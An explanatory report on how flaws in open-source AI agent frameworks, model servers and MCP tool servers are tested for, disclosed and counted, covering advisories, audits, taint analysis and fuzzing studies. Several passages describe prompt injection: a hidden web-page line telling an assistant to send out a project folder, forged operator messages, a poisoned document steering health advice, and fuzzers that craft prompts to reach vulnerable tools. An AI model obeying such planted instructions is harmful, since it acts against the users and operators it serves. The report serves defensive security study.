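# Security of open-source AI agent frameworks: how vulnerabilities are tested for, disclosed and patched across many projects

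## What is an open-source agent framework, and how is a flaw in one recorded?

An agent framework is software that lets a language model plan steps, call tools and act on other systems. A language model alone only produces text. The framework looks in that text for a call to a tool, such as a database search or a script, runs the tool, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next step. Many widely used frameworks are open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and build a product on it. Each project has maintainers, the people or organisations that accept changes and publish releases, and some of them do this in their spare time.

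Outside security firms keep finding flaws in agent frameworks, often the same flaw in one project after another. This is partly because an agent framework almost always runs with other software. It is built on general-purpose web software and depends on other open-source programs to connect to models and tools. A project that supplies code is called upstream of the projects that use it, and those projects are downstream of it.

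### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and save the summary in the project folder. The browser sends the request to a server that uses a web library such as Starlette, a small Python toolkit. Starlette turns the incoming data into a form that other code can use, lets the application check the employee's password or key, and passes the request to the function that matches its address. Here, that function belongs to an agent framework such as PraisonAI, which is also written in Python. The framework builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool that the model may call.

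The prompt then goes to a model gateway such as LiteLLM, which gives applications a single interface to many model providers and stores the access keys for all of them. If the company runs its own model, the gateway forwards the prompt to a model server such as vLLM, which loads the model onto graphics processors and computes the answer. The answer returns to the framework by the same path. In this case, it is text that names the fetch tool and gives the supplier's page as the argument. The framework fetches the page, adds its contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

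In its next answer, the model names a tool that writes files. The application reaches this tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard created by Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. The MCP project publishes a small filesystem server that reads and writes files inside folders its operator has chosen. With MCP's STDIO transport, the application starts the tool server as a local program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels that link commands in a terminal. The operating system, typically Linux, then writes the file with the permissions of the server's process.

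At several points on this route, data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. Security engineers call such a point a trust boundary.

| Layer | Example | What arrives across the boundary | What is at stake behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web library | Starlette | Requests from anyone who can reach the server | The choice of which code a request reaches |
| Agent framework | PraisonAI | Web pages, documents, the model's output | Tools, stored conversations, code execution |
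| Model gateway | LiteLLM | Requests from applications and their users | Keys and budgets for every model provider |
| Model server | vLLM | Prompts, downloaded model files | The model and costly hardware |
| MCP tool server | MCP filesystem server | Tool arguments that a model wrote | Files, databases, accounts |
| Operating system | Linux | Commands from the programs above | The whole machine |

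Web developers are least used to the agent framework's boundary. In an ordinary web application, a programmer decides in advance what happens after each request. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, and may do so just after reading a page that a stranger wrote. Developers should therefore be as suspicious of the model's output as they are of anything a stranger types into a form. If they treat it as the program's own data, they will leave out a check they would never omit on a login page.

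### Why an ordinary flaw costs more here

A missing permission check on a newspaper's website might expose unpublished drafts. The same mistake in an agent server lets an intruder use everything the agent can, which may include the company's keys for paid services, its private documents and a tool that runs code. Costa, in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, attributes the problem to developers shipping network interfaces and agent functions before building adequate access controls. Costa writes for Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data and so gains from concern about vulnerabilities, but the argument that an intruder gains the agent's powers doesn't depend on how many flaws there are.

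Defenders most fear remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. RCE usually takes some ingenuity in a word processor or an image viewer, because the program isn't meant to run a stranger's code and the attacker must force it to. But many agent frameworks run code by design, so an attacker may only have to reach that feature, and a weak login check or an unchecked argument can let them do so.

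Deserialization, which turns stored or transmitted bytes back into a program's objects, is a less obvious way to the same result. It is dangerous when the format can carry code. Python's built-in format, pickle, holds a list of instructions for rebuilding each object, and these can include calls to functions the sender chose. A program that loads a stranger's pickle file may therefore run the stranger's code before any later check can reject it. The problem is more common in AI software than in most other software because developers shared model files in pickle form for years, and servers that spread a model over several machines have to pass objects between them. Developers usually fix the flaw by switching to a format that stores only data.

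### Code flaws, prompt injection and malicious releases

News reports about insecure agents tend to mix up three kinds of trouble that call for different repairs.

A flaw in the code is a mistake that a maintainer can locate and correct. For example, a web library might misread an address, or a tool might pass on an argument without checking it. The maintainer fixes the code and releases a new version. If the fix is complete, installing that version removes the problem.

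In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The supplier's page in the example might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing the assistant to send the project folder to an outside address. The attack may succeed even if every program involved works as its developers intended, because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A new version of the web library or the framework does not remove this weakness, but developers can limit the damage by giving the agent fewer tools and narrower permissions, or by requiring a person's approval before risky steps.

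In a malicious package release, an attacker plants harmful code in the software that users download. The attacker may steal a maintainer's credentials, tamper with the system that builds releases, or publish a harmful package under a name similar to the real one. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. Releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, then installed a cryptocurrency miner. A careful review of the library's source code would not have caught it. Upgrading is not a complete fix either, because the malicious code may already have copied the keys on the machine, so the owner has to replace them.

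One attack can combine these. A hidden instruction may lead a model to pass a malicious argument to a tool, which may then run it as a command. Maintainers can add the missing argument check to the tool, but nobody can yet reliably stop the model from following the instruction. The records described next suit code flaws best, because they are designed for products with a faulty version and, usually, a fixed one.

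### Reading an advisory

A security advisory is a public notice that names the affected versions, the flaw and the fix, if there is one. Under coordinated disclosure, someone first reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, and the advisory comes out after they have had time to prepare a fix. OSV's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026) is a short example about the web library at the outer edge of the system above. OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) is both a public database and a format that divides an advisory into labelled fields, so that a program can compare it with the list of packages a company has installed.

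The `id` field holds CVE-2026-48710. A CVE identifier is a public number for one vulnerability. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE Program, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a CNA can be a vendor, an open-source project, a coordination centre, a bug-bounty service or a research group, and each covers an agreed range of products. The CNA reserves a number, then publishes a record with at least a description and one public reference. If the record is wrong, the CNA can mark it as rejected, but it stays on the list. For the Starlette flaw, the `cna_assigner` field contains "GitHub_M", meaning GitHub, the company that hosts the project's code. The program is also trying out a "Frontier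 AI Researcher" category within the existing CNA rules, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August.

The `aliases` field lists three other names for the same flaw. The GHSA alias identifies a GitHub security advisory. GitHub lets maintainers draft an advisory in private, next to the code, and request a CVE identifier from the same page. The request is optional, and Costa found that 12% of the advisories examined for Python packages from the first half of 2026 had no CVE identifier; for AI tools the share was 20%. The PYSEC alias comes from the Python community's database, and X41-2026-002 is the number that X41 D-Sec, a German security firm, gave the flaw in its advisory.

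The `details` field describes the mistake. Starlette chose which code to run from the path in the request, but it built the full address partly from the Host header, a line in which the sender names the website. It did not check that the header was well formed, so a malformed one could make the full address point to a different page from the one Starlette served. An application that based its security checks on the full address might therefore approve a request for a harmless page while Starlette served a protected one. The repaired version checks the header against the published grammar for such names and uses the server's own address if the check fails.

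The code CWE-444 in the record identifies the flaw's vulnerability class, a type of flaw that is defined by its cause and can occur in many programs. These classes are listed in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-444 covers cases in which two pieces of software interpret the same web request differently.

Scanning tools depend on the `affected` field. It gives the starting point as "0", meaning the beginning of the project's history, identifies the code change that fixed the flaw, and lists the vulnerable releases up to 1.0.0. Version 1.0.1 is safe. The Starlette record also links to eleven update notices from Red Hat, which ships the library inside its own products and had to issue its own fixes. Many CVE records are far less helpful. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks,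 2026) that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records contain no machine-readable name for the software.

Last comes `severity`, a string of abbreviations from which anyone can compute the CVSS score, a rating from 0 to 10 based on a flaw's technical properties. The abbreviations for Starlette mean that an attacker can work over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without help from a user, and that the harm is low for confidentiality, low for integrity (the attacker's power to alter data) and nil for availability. Version 3.1 of the standard gives each answer a weight. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, as the record assumes here, the calculation is:

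Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the three kinds of harm, each weighted 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four letters stand for the attacker's position, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges needed and the user's involvement. Starlette's impact is 2.514 and its exploitability is 3.887, the highest value possible. The sum of 6.401 rounds up to 6.5, which is rated "medium".

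GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) covers a related flaw in the vLLM model server, which X41 found during a source-code audit and which let outsiders use a model without the key that its operator had set. The exploitability score is again 3.887, but the record rates the harm to confidentiality and availability as high, which brings the total to 9.1, or "critical". GitLab files the flaw under both CWE-444 and "Trust Boundary Violation". The gap between the two scores is a rather poor guide to which flaw a given company should repair first, because whoever scores a web library cannot know what each downstream developer has put behind the faulty check. If an application uses that check to guard an agent's tools, "low" may be a serious underestimate.

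For years the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) routinely added its own score to a CVE, even where a CNA had already supplied one. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, ended that practice on 15 April 2026 and stopped trying to analyse every CVE, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The CNA's score may well be the only official one for a flaw in an agent framework. The CVE Program's own funding is more secure since CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract that had nearly lapsed in 2025, according to *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). But the program is also under strain, with more than 100,000 new CVEs in 2026 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

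Neither the advisory nor its score shows whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA lists exploited flaws separately, in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. It adds a flaw only if there is a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attacks count as evidence, even against a decoy machine, but scanning and published demonstration code do not. A directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June 2026 requires federal agencies to consider KEV status when they decide what to patch first, along with the exposure of the affected machine, how far an attacker could automate the exploit, and its technical impact. Flaws in AI tools lack CVE identifiers more often than flaws in other software. A flaw recorded only in a GitHub advisory cannot enter the catalog until a CNA assigns it an identifier, even if attackers are already using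 it.

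## How do outside researchers test these projects?

An advisory like the one for Starlette exists because someone looked for the flaw. Because the code is open, outside testers start with much the same material. They differ in how much paid time they have, whether they can ask the maintainers how the software is supposed to behave, and what they have to produce by the end.

| | Who pays | What testers can see | What they tend to miss |
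|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned audit | A foundation or company, sometimes the project itself | The source code, and usually the maintainers | Code outside the agreed scope, and anything added later |
| Vendor research | The security company | The source code and the company's own test installation | Obscure projects, and flaws that make a dull story |
| Academic tool | Universities and research funders | The source code of hundreds or thousands of projects | Flaws for which the tool has no rule, and programs it cannot run |
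| Bug bounty | A platform or its sponsors, for each accepted report | The source code and the tester's own copy | Slow work that may earn nothing |

### Commissioned audits

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges security reviews for open-source projects and finds sponsors for them. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, is a regular sponsor. In late 2024, OSTIF, Alpha-Omega and the security firm Ada Logics began reviewing 25 AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, who wrote up the review for Ada Logics, say the projects were chosen for their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to AI development. The list included LangChain, LlamaIndex and AutoGPT, but eight of the 25 were tools for training models, and only about five were agent frameworks, even on a broad definition.

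The reviewers first looked at how each project handled changes, dependencies and security reports. They then spent four hours per project reading code, or 100 hours in all. They didn't coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They reported their findings privately and never published which project had which flaw, so outsiders cannot check the individual findings.

The reviewers found ten flaws specific to AI software. Several were prompt injections. One application joined messages from users and operators into a single text and marked where each began and ended, but did not remove those markers from what users typed. A user could write something that appeared to come from the operator. In two other cases, an application fetched data for training or for the prompt from a remote source without verifying it. Anyone who took over the source could replace the data, and none of the 25 projects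 checked signatures or checksums that would have revealed the change. In another case, a hostile document in a user's collection made the model give harmful health advice and ignore other documents. The reviewers could demonstrate the harm but could not point to a faulty line of code, and they knew of no mechanism that would prevent it.

The review also showed that most of the projects had received little testing. Nineteen ran no security-focused static analysis, which examines code without running it. Twelve had no CVE from the previous two years, and the reviewers found no sign of earlier security work on any of these, so the lack of CVEs probably meant that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities. The reviewers set up continuous fuzzing, which repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs, for one project written in a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. It found nearly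 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

Korczynski and Korczynski mention that some projects were responsive, but do not record how many of the ten reports received an answer or a fix. Sixteen projects had no security policy with a contact for reporting vulnerabilities. Two were entirely inactive and two partly inactive, so some reports may have gone unread.

OSTIF's audit of the vLLM model server was a more usual arrangement. It began with a forum thread, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, in which OSTIF's executive director, Derek Zimmer, offered the project a free review. A maintainer replied that the project was open to the idea but most needed people to help fix things. Zimmer promised help with both the existing backlog and any new issues, and asked to continue by email. X41 D-Sec then carried out the audit, with OSTIF managing it and Alpha-Omega paying,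 according to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026). During the audit, a senior X41 analyst working by hand found the Starlette flaw. Amazon Web Services later paid part of the cost of finding and warning other affected projects.

Such audits are much more thorough than four hours of reading, but their scope is fixed. In January and February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Woeste, who runs OSTIF's communications, reports in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!* that the firm's engineers worked from the source code, used both manual and automated tests, and concentrated on the program files that ExecuTorch loads. An audit of this kind cannot catch flaws introduced in later releases. Audits are also scarce. Woeste (2026) counted five engagements under way in the middle of the year, across many kinds of open-source software.

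### Surveying many projects for the same mistake

A tester who suspects that a mistake is common can look for it in many projects at once. Christopher Lusk, an independent researcher who was fairly new to the field, spent a month doing this with nine agent frameworks. Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* dates the work to April 2025, but the year was probably 2026, because one of the nine, OpenClaw, did not exist until late 2025.

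Testers first need a rule for choosing projects, ideally one set before they see any results. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) started from a catalogue of 13,875 MCP server records. It kept servers whose GitHub repositories had at least ten stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and dropped archived projects. It also removed duplicates, because the catalogue listed one large repository 35 times. A minimum number of stars excludes abandoned experiments, but also the small projects that may have had the least scrutiny.

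Busy projects change their code daily, so the tester next records the exact commit, or saved state of the code, and examines only that version. Without that record, a maintainer can't tell whether a recent release already solved the problem, and nobody else can repeat the test.

To find the shared pattern, Lusk took each security check in the source code, looked for other routes to the same operation, and often found one that lacked the check. Many frameworks offer a visual editor that allows only certain steps or addresses, but the engine behind it accepts anything sent to it directly. Web developers have long known not to rely on checks in the user's browser, but agents add a risk because the model can also produce requests that the editor would block. Lusk found two more flaws in OpenClaw by reading its recent security fixes and looking for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code.

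A suspicious line of code may not be exploitable, because another part of the program may block the attack. The tester therefore installs a copy on an isolated machine and builds a test that shows whether the attack works without doing damage, for example by having the tool read a marker file that the tester placed outside its permitted folder. Isolation matters even when the test looks harmless. During the work by Ananto and colleagues, one MCP server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions that it had not opened. Testing a stranger's live service could expose real people's data and may be a crime. Lusk reproduced every finding at least three times, then reported each one privately with a demonstration that the maintainers could run.

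Lusk filed 18 advisories. Maintainers accepted and patched six and closed two as disputed or intended behaviour. Seven were still under embargo, and the other three are unaccounted for. Lusk found nothing to report in two frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw, and credits IronClaw's result partly to Rust, the language its developers used to rewrite OpenClaw's design. Rust may have helped, but a programmer can forget a permission check in any language, and Lusk spent only a month on nine frameworks. Ananto and colleagues later reproduced a weakness in how six frameworks, including CrewAI, turn a model's text into tool calls, so a clean result depends a good deal on what the tester was looking for.

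A survey should also report the number of affected projects as a share of those in which its method would have found the flaw if it had been there. This excludes projects that the tester never managed to run. Results from a few hand-picked projects can't be generalized to all projects, so readers can't infer much about how common such flaws are from Lusk's finding that seven of nine frameworks were affected.

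For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers went through them and found only 41 in which a language model had to take part in the attack. They left out doubtful cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Even so, using 2,888 as a measure of the new dangers of language models would overstate them many times over.

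### Tracing untrusted input to a dangerous operation

Reading code by hand is slow, and academic groups have automated parts of it. Suppose an agent has the following tool, invented for this example, which counts the lines in a note:

```python
def count_lines(filename, kind):
    if kind == "text":
        command = "wc -l notes/" + filename
        return run_in_shell(command)
    return "unsupported"
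```

The model supplies both arguments. The function adds the filename to a command and passes the whole line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some punctuation marks have a special meaning to a shell, so a filename containing them could make the shell run a second command. The developer could fix this by passing the filename separately, without a shell, and checking that the file is in the notes folder.

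Taint analysis can find the mistake without running the function. The analyser marks as tainted every value that an outsider might influence. The place where such a value enters the program is called a source, and an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data is called a sink. Here `filename` is tainted, so `command`, which contains it, becomes tainted too. The analyser reports the path from `filename` through `command` to the sink, `run_in_shell`. In a large program the path may cross dozens of functions, so an analyser can work from both ends. It finds the functions that tainted data can reach and the functions from which data can reach a sink, and only functions in both sets need a closer look.

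The difficult part is judging the checks along the way. If the developer had allowed only letters and digits in `filename`, the report would be a false alarm. But a check may look adequate and still fail. The coding assistant gpt-engineer tested whether a file path began with the right folder, but did so before resolving the parts of the path that can lead out of that folder.

A fuzzer does run the function, thousands of times with changing inputs. Random changes would waste most of those runs here, because the function returns early unless `kind` is exactly "text". A directed fuzzer measures how close each run came to a target, in this case the line that calls the shell. It keeps the inputs that came closer and changes them further. Once it has found "text", it can mainly vary `filename`. To keep the test harmless, the researcher replaces `run_in_shell` with a stand-in that only records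 the command. If the recorded command would have made a real shell run something extra, the flaw is confirmed.

Testing a complete agent is also harder because an attacker usually cannot call `count_lines` directly and has to write a prompt that leads the model to call it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) addresses this problem with AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer. AgentFuzz uses a language model to write opening prompts suited to an application's functions, then uses feedback from each run to choose which prompts to develop further. The researchers analysed only 20 agent applications, partly because someone has to install each one and get it working before a fuzzer can test it.

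*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returned to taint analysis to cover far more projects. Its main change was to treat the model's answers as the source. TaintP2X recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model and 236 sinks, and traces the model's answers to those sinks in Python code. A language model helps to identify calls that developers have wrapped in their own functions. It also discards paths where outsiders cannot influence the prompt and paths that include an adequate check.

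He and colleagues first tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws. It found 27, while AgentFuzz, an older tool, found seven. They recorded that AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the 35 cases, either because it did not support the software or because it did not cover that kind of flaw. On the remaining 12, TaintP2X found ten and AgentFuzz found seven. Most of the difference therefore comes from how many cases each tool can analyse.

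The researchers then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars each. After automatic pruning, it flagged 114 repositories. The researchers judged 78 of these alarms correct and 36, almost a third, false. Some false alarms came from functions that resembled calls to a model, and others from programs with checks that took effect only at runtime. Pruning had also removed four real cases. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven flaws and had fixed five by the time of publication. Reports that developers did not answer may still be correct.

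### The 253 flaws in 118 MCP servers

On 13 October 2026 the trade site GBHackers reported 253 vulnerabilities in 343 tools on 118 MCP servers (Divya, 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*). The figures came from a study that Ananto and colleagues had released four days earlier. There are fewer vulnerabilities than affected tools because one mistake in shared code can affect several tools, and fewer servers than tools because a single server may offer dozens of them.

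The study's fuzzer, ToFu, starts with the descriptions a model reads to learn what each tool is for. A web address and a file path are both just strings of text in a programming language, but the description may add that the path must be inside a workspace, which gives the tester a requirement to check. ToFu has 74 checks. A language model picks the ones that suit each argument and writes the first test inputs, but ordinary code decides whether the tool violated the requirement.

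For servers written in Python, ToFu records which files the tool opens, which commands it starts and which addresses it contacts. It cannot record this activity for JavaScript servers, so there it mainly looks for inputs that the tool accepted but should have refused. For instance, one tool for taking screenshots of web pages would also return pictures of private files on its own machine. A conventional fuzzer, which detects crashes, would have missed this because every call finished normally.

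ToFu produced 508 candidate flaws. In a manual review the researchers rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253:

| Kind of flaw | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text unchanged, which is dangerous if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An outsider can add false lines to the server's log |
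| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address that should be off limits |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out private data |
| Command injection | 3 | The tool runs an outsider's command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file after use |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the 253 findings and usually do less harm than the others. Divya's article mentions path traversal, log injection, data exfiltration and command bypass but leaves out reflected output, by far the largest group. The 64 path traversals are reason enough for concern in tools that handle private files, but far from all 253 findings would let an attacker take over a machine.

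The researchers found 1,404 repositories that offered at least one tool. They could install and start 482 of these, and could carry out at least one tool call in 417. In 273, at least one tool completed a call on a test input without an error such as a missing password or database. They divide the 118 affected servers by those 273, which gives 43%. This is much fairer than dividing by the 13,875 catalogue records, but it may be somewhat too high, because the 273 could leave out careful servers that refused every hostile input as well as servers that did not work. The share is 28% if all 417 are counted.

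The figure for tools, by contrast, is too low. Counting all 3,405 tools on the 273 servers gives a share of one in ten with a flaw. But ToFu managed to execute only about 1,500 of them in a typical full run, and counting only that number gives a share closer to one in four.

ToFu certainly also missed flaws. The researchers ran five other testing methods on the same servers, and at least one of them raised an alarm on 88 servers where ToFu had no verified finding. Many of those alarms were for problems ToFu does not test for, and some were probably false. But in about 63% of the servers that only the other methods flagged, ToFu never reached the tool's own code because the server failed to start, froze or rejected every input. Three identical runs of one minute per tool each produced about 430 candidates before manual review, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. ToFu also tests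 one call at a time, so it cannot find a flaw that needs several calls in sequence. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) attempts to fuzz such multi-tool workflows.

### Bug bounties

A bounty platform pays outsiders for flaws that it accepts. Ma and colleagues drew their list of 230 components from huntr, which they describe as the largest such platform for AI software. A bounty can attract many more people than an audit, and they choose where to look. They earn nothing for examining a project thoroughly and finding no flaws, so bounties produce hardly any reports of that result. Spending weeks to understand one flaw is also risky for them, because the platform may not accept it.

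Many of the reports that outside researchers submit are of no use to the project. The huntr page *vllm-project / vllm* lists five reports from 26 to 30 March 2026, three marked "not applicable" and two marked as duplicates. One of the rejected reports was about the safety behaviour of a Llama model, which vLLM only runs. The page gives the time to a first response as 13 days and the time to a review as 21 days. Someone has to read every report before rejecting it, which is a real burden for a project whose greatest need is people to fix things.

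### What a security firm gains from a finding

Security companies publish research partly to win customers, so they have reason to make each finding sound as large as possible. Citing download totals is an easy way to do this, but a package can have far more downloads than installations because automated builds may download it again every time they run. Only some of those installations will use the faulty function where attackers can reach it.

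Companies also give flaws memorable names. The Starlette flaw became "BadHost", with its own website and a free scanner run by X41 and two other firms. The title of one web page about it, *BadHost*, describes a bypass across "most of the Python AI stack", and OSTIF wrote that the affected projects make up the vast majority of Python infrastructure for language models. Both descriptions count the software that contains Starlette, but not every server running that software is open to attack. *GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6* (2026), a copy of vLLM's advisory kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists vLLM servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx as unaffected.

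OSTIF also complained, with good reason, that Starlette's "medium" rating severely understated the danger to downstream projects. OSTIF, which does not sell security products, explained the publicity by saying that users were slow to install the fixed version. A catchy name may help get people to update, even if it is also good marketing.

The number of alarms from a commercial scanner is harder to trust. When Ananto and colleagues ran Cisco's MCP scanner on their 273 servers, it flagged 46, 29 of them based only on text-matching rules. These rules match words in a tool's description that suggest powerful abilities, such as running scripts or sending email. A tool that runs scripts deserves caution, but running scripts may be the reason its owner installed it.

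Readers can check some parts of a vendor's account without trusting the vendor. For example, a post by OX Security, which sells security software, describes how an invalid image could make vLLM reveal a memory address in an error message, which would help an attacker exploit a second flaw in an image decoder. The post links to the code change that removed such addresses from vLLM's messages, so a programmer can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. A CVE record is useful for finding the affected versions, but it is weaker evidence that a flaw is serious, because the company that found the flaw may be authorized to assign CVE numbers and may have assigned that one itself. A merged patch at least shows that the maintainers, who had little to gain from publicity about their own mistake, agreed that the code needed to change.

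## How many flaws are being found, and of what kinds?

Nobody knows how many flaws agent frameworks contain, because researchers can count only those that someone has found and published. The broadest recent count is by Costa for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database. The underlying records are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

### Six months of Python advisories

Costa counted 1,352 advisories that GitHub's Advisory Database published for PyPI packages between January and June 2026, excluding withdrawn advisories and those GitHub had not reviewed. Of these, 347 concerned AI tools, 160 concerned web applications and frameworks, and 845 concerned everything else, such as libraries that read PDF files. "AI tools" is a much broader group than agent frameworks. It includes the vLLM model server, the LiteLLM gateway and Open WebUI, a chat interface that had more advisories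 (78) than any other package. Django had 16, the most of any traditional web framework.

Advisories about AI tools made up 16% of the total in January and 34% in June. They were also more likely to be rated "High" or "Critical" (a CVSS score of at least 7.0), at 71% compared with 45% for the rest.

GitHub's review process biases the sample. Segal (2026) studied more than 288,000 GitHub advisories from 2019 to 2025 and found that GitHub reviews only a fraction of them. It usually reviews advisories quickly when they begin in a project's own GitHub repository, and takes longer when they arrive through the NVD. Costa's count therefore over-represents projects that publish their own advisories on GitHub, and it may be missing some NVD records from the last months of the period.

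Costa grouped the flaws by the CWE labels in the records. A dash in the table means Costa does not list that kind of flaw among the group's most common.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | AI tools | Web applications and frameworks | Other packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | The program does not check whether a user may do what they ask | 12% | – | – |
| Insecure direct object reference | A user can open someone else's record by supplying its identifier | 9% | – | – |
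| Missing authentication | The program does not check who the user is | 8% | – | – |
| Code injection | The program runs an outsider's text as code | 8% | – | – |
| Path traversal | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Server-side request forgery | The server contacts an address that should be off limits | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross-site scripting | An outsider's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser | – | 15% | 6% |
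| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should keep private | – | 11% | – |
| Resource exhaustion | An outsider can use up the machine's memory or processing time | – | – | 6% |

Path traversal is as common in ordinary libraries as in AI tools, but AI tools differ in their access control flaws. Missing authorization, insecure direct object references and missing authentication together make up about three in ten of the AI flaws, whereas most flaws in mature web projects involve what they display or reveal.

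Simple scanners are poor at finding missing permission checks. Taint analysis is little help, because an operation such as deleting a project is normal and does harm only when the wrong person requests it. Finding these flaws requires working out who should be allowed to do what, so they tend to be found when a person, or a more capable tool, reads a project closely.

### One project with 120 advisories

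PraisonAI, the agent framework in the earlier example, accounts for 120 of the 347 AI advisories. They came out in bursts, including 38 on 18 June alone, and several trace a flaw line by line through the code in the same style. Costa takes this as a sign of systematic auditing but could not tell whether the auditors had used AI. The effect on the half-year's totals is large:

With PraisonAI: 347 ÷ 1,352 = 26%

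Without PraisonAI: (347 − 120) ÷ (1,352 − 120) = 227 ÷ 1,232 = 18%

The severity gap depends less on PraisonAI. Of its advisories, 83% were High or Critical, and leaving them out lowers the share for AI tools from 71% to about 65%, still well above the 45% for other packages.

Costa also recounted the monthly figures without PraisonAI and still found growth, from 16 AI advisories in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. But disclosures of all kinds were rising in 2026, so the AI share of the total is a better test of whether advisories for AI tools were increasing faster than those for other software. In June, the 47 advisories from other AI projects and at least 38 from PraisonAI made up 34% of the total, so the total was about 250 or more. Without those 38, the AI share would have been 47 of 212, or 22%, and it would be lower still if PraisonAI had more than 38. Other AI projects'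 share may well have risen since January, but much of the apparent doubling came from PraisonAI.

### What a single advisory stands for

A project's total also depends on how finely people divide the reports. PraisonAI Platform is a server where teams keep their agents and projects in shared workspaces. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai-Platform package* (2026) lists 17 advisories for it, and 16 of them are caused by two missing checks.

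When a user requested an agent, the server checked that the user belonged to the workspace named in the request, but not that the agent did. A member of one workspace could therefore read, change or delete another workspace's agent if they had its identifier. Seven advisories cover this flaw in agents, projects, issues, comments, labels, activity logs and links between issues. Five more cover actions that any member could take but only an owner or administrator should, such as deleting a workspace. The remaining four describe one or both problems as a whole, so they overlap with the other twelve.

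GCVE's *CVE-2026-47415* and *CVE-2026-47419*, two records in a European vulnerability database, cover faulty lookups for issues and agents. Both link to the same code change, but they can still be counted separately. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should give separate identifiers to flaws that developers could fix independently, and a single identifier if it is unsure whether they could. These lookups were in different parts of the code, so a developer could have fixed one and forgotten the other. The rules leave much to each CNA's judgement, and they don't govern how many advisories a maintainer publishes on GitHub.

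GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonaiagents package* (2026) includes a single advisory that covers nine ways of storing conversations and 52 places where PraisonAI put unchecked text into a database query. An earlier fix had repaired only one storage option. If someone had divided this report as finely as those for the platform, it might have produced nine advisories. The same page lists three titles twice, so counting its entries gives too high a number.

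Combined databases contain duplicates. Ma and colleagues retrieved 3,790 records from GitHub, the NVD and OSV for their list of AI components, and only 2,888 remained after they merged those that described the same flaw. Adding up advisories by package can also count the same one more than once. Some PraisonAI advisories apply to more than one of the project's three packages, so the packages' totals add up to more than 120.

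### Why a high count need not mean danger

Costa's data includes six advisories for LangChain and its sibling packages and 120 for PraisonAI. Auditors may have spent far more time on PraisonAI in those six months, so the difference is not evidence that LangChain is twenty times safer. All 120 PraisonAI advisories name a fixed version, so a company that keeps PraisonAI up to date may be at less risk than one using an obscure framework with no advisories.

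A project can have many advisories but few severe ones. The web library aiohttp had 29, but only 3% were rated High or Critical, and none of the 26 for the PDF library pypdf were. The danger also depends on how the software is set up, as with the Starlette flaw. One flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning work, lets an outsider run code without logging in, but only if the operator has switched on job execution and approved a privileged function.

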